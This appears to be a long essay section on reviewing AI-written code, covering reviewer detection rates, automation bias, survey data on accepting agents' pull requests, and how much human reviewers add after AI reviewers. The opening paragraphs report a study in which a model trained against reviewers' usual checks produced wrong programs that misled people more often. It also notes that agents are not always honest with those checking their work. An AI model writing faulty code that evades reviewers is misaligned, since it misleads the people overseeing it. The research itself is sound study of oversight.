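The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and ran slightly more tests, so they were not being lazier. But the wrong programs had become less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for first. Many also passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, its wrong programs misled people far less often.

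The model was tiny by current standards and the sample was small, so these rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The mechanism matters more. If developers train a model against the checks that reviewers usually make, the remaining faults will tend to be those that reviewers don't check for. Then q, the chance of a defect, and p, the chance that a reviewer finds it, could fall together. The pair-programming experiments also assume that the author is honest with the person checking the work, but tests have shown that AI agents are not always honest.

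Reviewers may miss bugs even when they spend a long time on the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that human contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task and still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than AI critics did. The contractors had experience with Python but sometimes lacked knowledge of a program's subject.

### Experience, difficulty and familiarity

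Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that general programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. This may be partly because their participants were fairly similar. Their average age was 27, and most had between one and ten years of experience. The functions were also short, so long experience with large systems may not have helped much.

Participants did better when they could compare each part of an assertion directly with the description of the function, and worse on assertions with "if this, then that" conditions. The incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but this did not explain why participants were so much worse at recognising them. Short code can therefore be hard to review if the fault is a special case that the description doesn't mention.

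*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment in which 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot. Even though they knew that the researchers would assess security, none of them wrote a fully secure program under either condition, whatever their background, and many did not realise that theirs was insecure. These developers were checking their own work, but the result suggests that general experience cannot replace knowledge of the relevant kind of fault.

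None of these studies varied how well reviewers knew the code base, so they cannot show how much familiarity helps with AI-written changes. The assertions and student programs were small and self-contained, and no participant had maintained the surrounding system. Bosu and colleagues found that people at Microsoft who had reviewed a file before made more useful comments on it, but that evidence comes from human-written code.

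Familiarity with a project could matter more when an AI writes the code, because only someone who knows the project's unwritten rules will notice when the AI breaks them. But familiarity could also help less if the AI writes in a style the maintainers don't recognise. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners said unfamiliar style made AI-written code harder to understand, though experienced maintainers may cope with it better.

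### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues, who describe developers skipping critical review and rating AI-written code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check.

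Difficult code takes longer to check, so reviewers may rely on the AI most for the changes where it is most likely to be wrong. This is a problem for the idea that a second person helps most on difficult work, because her contribution depends on whether she checks the code or only approves it.

The experiments with labels don't support the simplest version of automation bias, in which people relax as soon as they learn that an AI wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues' participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, and Butler and colleagues' participants rated it no higher. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a bias towards accepting AI output may explain why people missed so many incorrect assertions, but their study had no human-written assertions for comparison. People may simply find it harder to spot a fault than to confirm that something is right, whoever wrote it.

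A reviewer could also trust a change because of the information attached to it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns of a hypothetical case in which an AI tool links a small change to an unrelated issue in the project's task list. If the change's author approves the link without checking it, reviewers may judge the change against the wrong purpose.

In experiments with AI decision aids, people relied on wrong answers less often when they had to work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort. A code reviewer could similarly write down what a change should do, and a few cases that might break it, before opening the code. Reviewers in Müller's first Karlsruhe experiment had written their own solutions, but a reviewer who did that for every AI-written change would lose much of the time the AI saved.

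The volume of AI-written code may also make reviewers less effective over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses online discussions among practitioners. Some practitioners describe a feedback loop in which large volumes of AI-written code lead to shallow reviews, reviewers learn less about the code base from these reviews, and their later reviews get worse. These are opinions, but they fit the earlier evidence that a reviewer's knowledge of a file comes partly from reviewing it.

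### What reviewers do with agents' pull requests

Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations from real projects. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that reviewers found more faults, or that they had to repeat their instructions to the agent. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, which found that reviewers often raised documentation, style, testing and security as well as correctness.

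Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Of those surveyed, 78% had seen the number needing review increase since such requests became common in their projects. The researchers asked how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

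| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 80% | 62% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Operations that run at the same time | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

Respondents wanted more explanation for risky changes regardless of who wrote them, so an AI author could hardly lower their willingness any further. The largest gap was for restructuring. Such a change can be routine to write, but to be sure that nothing else has changed, a reviewer may need to understand all the code that depends on it. A team that chose what to review based on how hard it was to write could therefore skip changes that are hard to check.

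The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and was specifically about additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits. The answers also describe what people say they would do, not what they have done.

To protect their time, two-thirds of respondents wanted the automated tests to pass before they began a detailed review of an AI-written pull request, and 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose. Many postponed or skipped requests that had a vague AI-written description (65%) or were very large and not clearly divided into parts (51%).

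These conditions move some of the work back to the person submitting the change, who has to explain it and show that it works. But an agent can also write a clear description and many tests. One respondent had stopped skimming AI-written tests because they often missed important special cases while appearing to cover everything. A submitter who doesn't understand the change will find it harder to meet a requirement to explain it in her own words.

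Newcomers may also be worse off. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 code repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the additional rejections may have been deserved, but stricter conditions can also keep out people who would have learned the project and later become reviewers.

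### Why acceptance says little about defects

Researchers can easily count how many of an agent's pull requests a project accepts, but this count is an imperfect measure of code quality. A project may reject sound code because it duplicates other work or doesn't fit the project's plans. It may also accept faulty code because nobody noticed the fault or nobody reviewed the code.

Even when reviewers judge only correctness, agents with very different fault rates can have similar acceptance rates. Suppose 10% of one agent's changes are faulty and 30% of another's are, and reviewers accept 74% of the sound changes and 51% of the faulty ones, as they did in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment.

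| | Changes with a fault | Changes accepted | Accepted changes with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 10% | 72% | 7% |
| Second agent | 30% | 67% | 23% |

The second agent makes three times as many faulty changes, but its acceptance rate is only five percentage points lower. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, approval rose sharply while correctness hardly changed. A project that compared agents by acceptance rate could therefore prefer the one whose faults are harder for reviewers to notice.

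Defects that appear later are a better measure, but an incomplete one. They are counted only if someone uses the faulty code, notices the failure and traces it to the change that caused it, and errors corrected earlier are left out. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines the records of one code base written entirely by AI and finds errors in 15 of 105 instances of code generation. All 15 were corrected before the code entered the project's history, and only four were in the code itself rather than its tests. In the formula, q should therefore describe the faults that remain when the reviewer begins, which may be much rarer than the faults an agent makes while working.

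### Should the submitter's seniority decide who reviews?

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon planned to make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to Fortune (2026). The report followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements. It says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. The reported rule is therefore not evidence of Amazon's practice, but other companies might consider a similar rule.

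The experiment with consultants gives some support to such a rule, since juniors working alone on the delegated coffee machine failed far more often than seniors. But those consultants wrote the code themselves. When an AI writes it, the submitter affects q mainly through her instructions and the faults she catches before submitting. Experience did not predict who could catch faulty assertions, and no group of developers in the Copilot experiment wrote fully secure code.

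Seniority is also a poor indicator of familiarity with the code. A rule based on rank would require extra approval for a change by the junior engineer who maintains a module, but not for one by a senior engineer who has just joined the team. The senior engineer who approves the junior's change may not know the module either, and the review could then take more effort than it saves, as in the earlier example of a hard task.

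Butler and colleagues found that reviewers rated identical code lower when they thought a junior had written it. They also cite records of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers were much less likely than juniors to meet strong resistance from reviewers. They estimate very roughly that bias could account for a third of that difference. If a company checks juniors' changes more closely, it will find more of the faults in them, and its records may seem to confirm that juniors need closer checking.

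A company could instead choose which changes get an extra check based on L, the loss from a missed defect. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a CNBC report of an internal Amazon note that proposed "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Such a policy covers senior engineers' mistakes as well as juniors', but the extra check would still need someone who knows that part of the site.

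## When an AI has already reviewed the code

Many changes now reach a human reviewer after an AI has commented on them. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, sorted 207 GitHub projects into three groups by how they had adopted AI reviewers. After projects began using review agents, which can search the code base and run tools before commenting, the agents took part in an average of 36%, 76% or 93% of pull requests, depending on the group. The studies that measured how many faults people find in AI output did not give them an AI review to start from. A person who reviews after an AI, like a second human reviewer, can reduce defects only by finding what the first reviewer missed.

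### What the first review leaves

Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects. An AI reviewer finds 60 of them, and a human working alone would find 50. If the two detect defects independently, the human finds half of the 40 that the AI missed, which adds 20. If her 50 are all among the AI's 60, she adds nothing. If the two overlap as little as possible, she finds all 40 that the AI missed and only 10 that it found.

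| Defects that both would find | Found by the AI | Added by the human | Found together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (complete overlap) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 30 (independent detection) | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 (least possible overlap) | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Someone who knows only the two detection rates can't tell whether the human review is worthless or removes every remaining defect.

An earlier AI review changes q and p in the formula q × p × L − c. If authors fix what the AI finds, q falls, and p becomes the human's detection rate among the remaining defects. On the hard task in the earlier example, q was 0.4, a missed defect took up 20 hours and a review took two. After an AI has removed 60% of the defects, q is 0.16. The human then has to find 62.5% of the remaining defects for the review to break even, up from 25%.

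*The End of Code Review* cites research in which AI agents found the same categories of defect as human reviewers, such as correctness errors and security weaknesses. This doesn't show how much a human reviewer adds, because two reviewers can find different defects in the same category.

### Bugs that reviewers caught and bugs that escaped

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured the overlap between human and AI reviewers on real bugs. They collected 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects that had each introduced a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer had spotted the bug before the change was merged, and in the rest it came to light later. AI review agents then examined the same changes, and a bug counted as found if it appeared among an agent's top five comments. The last two columns for the older model are calculated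 from the published rates.

| Agent's model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs that had escaped | All bugs | Added by humans | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 20.5 points | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 10.2 points | 82.1% |

If people's chance of finding a bug didn't depend on whether Opus 5 had found it, they would have caught half of the 28.1% of bugs it missed, adding 14 percentage points. They added 10.2, so bugs that were hard for the agent tended to be hard for people too. The human contribution also halved in five months as the models improved, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

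Human reviewers score 50% because the test used equal numbers of caught and escaped bugs. If reviewers in practice catch only 30% of bugs, they would add about 6 points to Opus 5's score. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet. The 82.1% was calculated from separate reviews, in which no human saw an agent's comments.

The odds of catching a maintainability problem were 2.7 times as high for people as for agents, but people did worse on severe bugs and on reliability. The agents did much worse on a further 800 changes from two large repositories inside one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, so a reviewer who knows such a system has more left to find.

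*The End of Code Review* argues that an agent has a structural advantage because it can take in the whole file, the tests and the code's history at once. But the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so access was rarely the problem. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the code should have done. A human who trusts the same description could make the same mistake.

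AI and human reviewers seem to overlap much less when researchers count comments instead of bugs. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements people had suggested on 179 pull requests. About 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful. Many such suggestions are matters of judgement, so two human reviewers might not repeat each other's either. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that more than 95% of agents' comments concern improvements or defects, whereas people also ask questions to understand the change, discuss testing and pass on knowledge.

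Low overlap between reviewers' findings can also suggest that many problems remain unfound. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of software usability rather than code, human inspectors reported 72 problems. Two AI systems found 33 of those and 55 others. If the humans and the AI systems detected problems independently, the AI systems found about 46% of all problems, the same share as they found of the humans' 72. Their 88 finds would then imply a total of about 192 problems, including 65 that neither group found.

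### Rules that are not in the code

An AI reviewer's detection rate can range from 0% to 100% depending on the kind of defect. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five short Python functions and had Claude review each function five times, then did the same with two other sets of five.

Claude had written the code in both sets. The first set contained textbook mistakes, such as a search loop that stops one step too early or too late, and Claude found every bug in every run. The second set's five bugs were mistakes only by the conventions of a particular profession. Claude always found three of them, including a flat tax rate where the rule called for brackets, and found a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth. The code estimated interest rates between two known points with a standard mathematical method, but not the one bond markets use. In all five runs, Claude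 raised some other concern and declared the calculation correct.

In an earlier version of the second set, the description inside each function stated the convention. Zietsman removed those descriptions because a reviewer given the rule only needs to compare the code with it.

The third set went to four AI reviewers. The table shows in how many of five runs each one found the bug.

| What the function handles | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
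|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ships' registration numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. In every run, Claude said the swapped values were the official ones. A reviewer who didn't know the correct reserves and asked Claude to confirm the values would have become more confident in the error.

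Zietsman argues that an AI reviewer from the same model family as the code's author shares the author's blind spots, and that a reviewer from another family shares fewer. The results give this only slight support. Claude and Codex come from different companies but missed the same two bugs. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, but it always missed one bug that Claude always found, and it found another of those bugs in only two of five runs. Gemini did catch one function that the others missed. However, six models outside the panel designed the third set together, so none of the four was reviewing its own family's work the way Claude was in the first two sets.

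No human reviewers took part. The results suggest that a human might help with rules that a model has never seen or has learned wrongly, such as a company's unpublished policy. But a programmer who knows the code base and not the rules for aircraft fuel would probably miss that bug too.

### Repeated runs on a few cases

Each reviewer in the third set made 25 reviews, five on each of five functions, but the four repeat runs on each function added almost no evidence. In 19 of the table's 20 cells the count is either 0 or 5, meaning all five runs gave the same result.

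In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested several versions of an AI review on eight pieces of code with planted defects, running each version three times on each piece. A version that made one pass over the code found the defect in 14 of 24 runs, and a version that made two passes found it in 22. If all the runs were independent and the two versions equally good, a gap that large would arise only 1.7% of the time.

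The runs were far from independent. Across the four versions compared, 21 of the 32 sets of three runs either all found the defect or all missed it. Kwon therefore treated each piece of code as one observation. The two-pass version did better on five and equally well on three. If the versions were equally good, each of those five differences could as easily have gone the other way, and the chance that all five would point in the same direction is:

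2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%

That is above the usual 5% threshold, and correcting for the paper's four comparisons raises it to 25%. Publication bias favours papers that would have ended their analysis at 1.7%.

A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that clustered runs are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per case, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same case. If ρ is 0.8, Kwon's 24 runs provide about as much information as nine independent runs. Even unlimited repeats on the same eight cases would provide no more than ten independent runs would.

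Repeats are still useful for measuring how much a system's results vary. Two of Kwon's versions used identical instructions for their first pass, yet one found the defect in 15 runs and the other in 20. Most of the apparent benefit of the second pass came from such differences in the first, and the second pass itself added only two of the eight extra detections. Kwon concludes that the experiment was too small to show whether there is an effect, and estimates that a useful test would need 12 to 25 cases.

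The same correction applies to Zietsman's comparison of AI reviewers. Gemini found the bug in 20 of 25 runs and Amazon Q in 7. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. But counted by function, Gemini did better on three and equally well on two, and a result this one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance 25% of the time.

### Reviews that describe the defect and pass the patch

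Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used many cases instead of many repeats in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a closer comparison with the official fix. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The table shows the share of the 55 wrong patches that each model accepted.

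| Effort | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67% | 65% | 78% |
| Medium | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| High | 45% | 49% | 51% |

The reduction from low to high effort was statistically significant for Opus, the only model whose analysis the researchers had registered in advance. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every effort level.

The acceptance rates probably overstate how many real defects the models missed. A language model later judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test checked for behaviour that the reported problem did not require. Of the other 23, Opus accepted 13 at low effort and 8 at high effort, and the difference is no longer significant.

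Adding a second AI reviewer would have helped less than expected from each reviewer's separate rate. Opus at medium effort stopped 29 of the wrong patches. Haiku at high effort stopped 27, but Opus also stopped 22 of those, so adding Haiku would have stopped only 5 more. If the two models had caught errors independently, it would have stopped about 13 more. Both models come from one family, so a reviewer from outside it might add more.

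Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, they identified the defect that made the patch wrong in their written feedback, and in another 64 they identified part of it. They were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so they may have noticed the defect and judged it unimportant. Language models also classified the feedback, and no person checked the classifications.

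Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches, and its feedback named the defect in 16 of the 28 it accepted. A human who read only the verdict would miss those 16 defects, while someone who also read the feedback would have had a chance to stop 43 of the wrong patches. The reader would still have to decide which concerns mattered, which takes knowledge of the project but less searching than a full review. Shen and colleagues did not categorize the feedback on correct patches that the models accepted, so nobody knows how many harmless concerns a human would have to read to find the serious ones.

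A human who reviews only accepted patches also sees a smaller share of wrong ones. If one patch in six is wrong, as in the collection these came from, about 9% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort are wrong. That roughly halves q, but each patch still takes as long to read.

### Faster decisions after an agent's review

Many human reviewers do little more than respond to the AI agent. Zhong and colleagues analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects, covering the periods before and after the projects adopted AI reviewers. In 75% to 95% of the reviews that an agent began or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then wrote one short comment. In one such comment, the reviewer said they could not reproduce the bug but thought the fix looked reasonable.

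Decisions became faster in two of the three groups of projects after agents took part. Review time per thousand lines of code fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in one group and from 10.4 days to 5.9 in the other. The third group, which had adopted earlier AI reviewers rapidly, showed no significant change.

Quality did not improve by the paper's measure, the presence of "review smells", which are warning signs such as very large changes and missing descriptions. At least one smell appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews from the periods when projects used AI reviewers, and in 78% to 94% of reviews that involved generative AI. Most of the gap came from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will show this smell almost automatically. The comparison is therefore little evidence about defects, which Zhong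 and colleagues did not count. Projects also chose which changes to give to agents, so the faster decisions may partly reflect that choice.

### People who start from an AI's comments

The overlap calculations assume that people search the code as thoroughly after an AI's review as they would without one. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who reviewed small programs with planted issues. Most of the issues concerned maintainability, and the rest were functional defects. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time.

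ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers found a median of 50% without its help and the same 50% with it. If they had searched independently and kept everything ChatGPT found, the two together would have reached about 71%:

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

So the developers added roughly 8 percentage points instead of 29, though the comparison is approximate because it mixes an average with medians. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and mostly stayed on the lines it had commented on, although ChatGPT had missed serious faults, such as a conversion to base 16 that used base 8.

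The AI review did not save time either. In a third condition, developers received a review that correctly listed every planted issue, but they still took about as long as those who started without a review. They had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports a similar pattern for OpenAI contractors who reviewed model-written code. Contractors who started from an AI critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone. They removed comments more often than they added any, and their final reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. In that experiment, the contractors mainly cut false alarms, which saves the developer's time.

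Both experiments used models that are now more than two years old. A better AI review leaves fewer defects for people to find, but may also give them less reason to look beyond it. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers in 2026, and 46% were often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments. In the example with 100 defects, this should bring the human's contribution closer to the 20 that independent detection would give. But she would need the time for a full review, and the AI would already have reported many of the defects she found.
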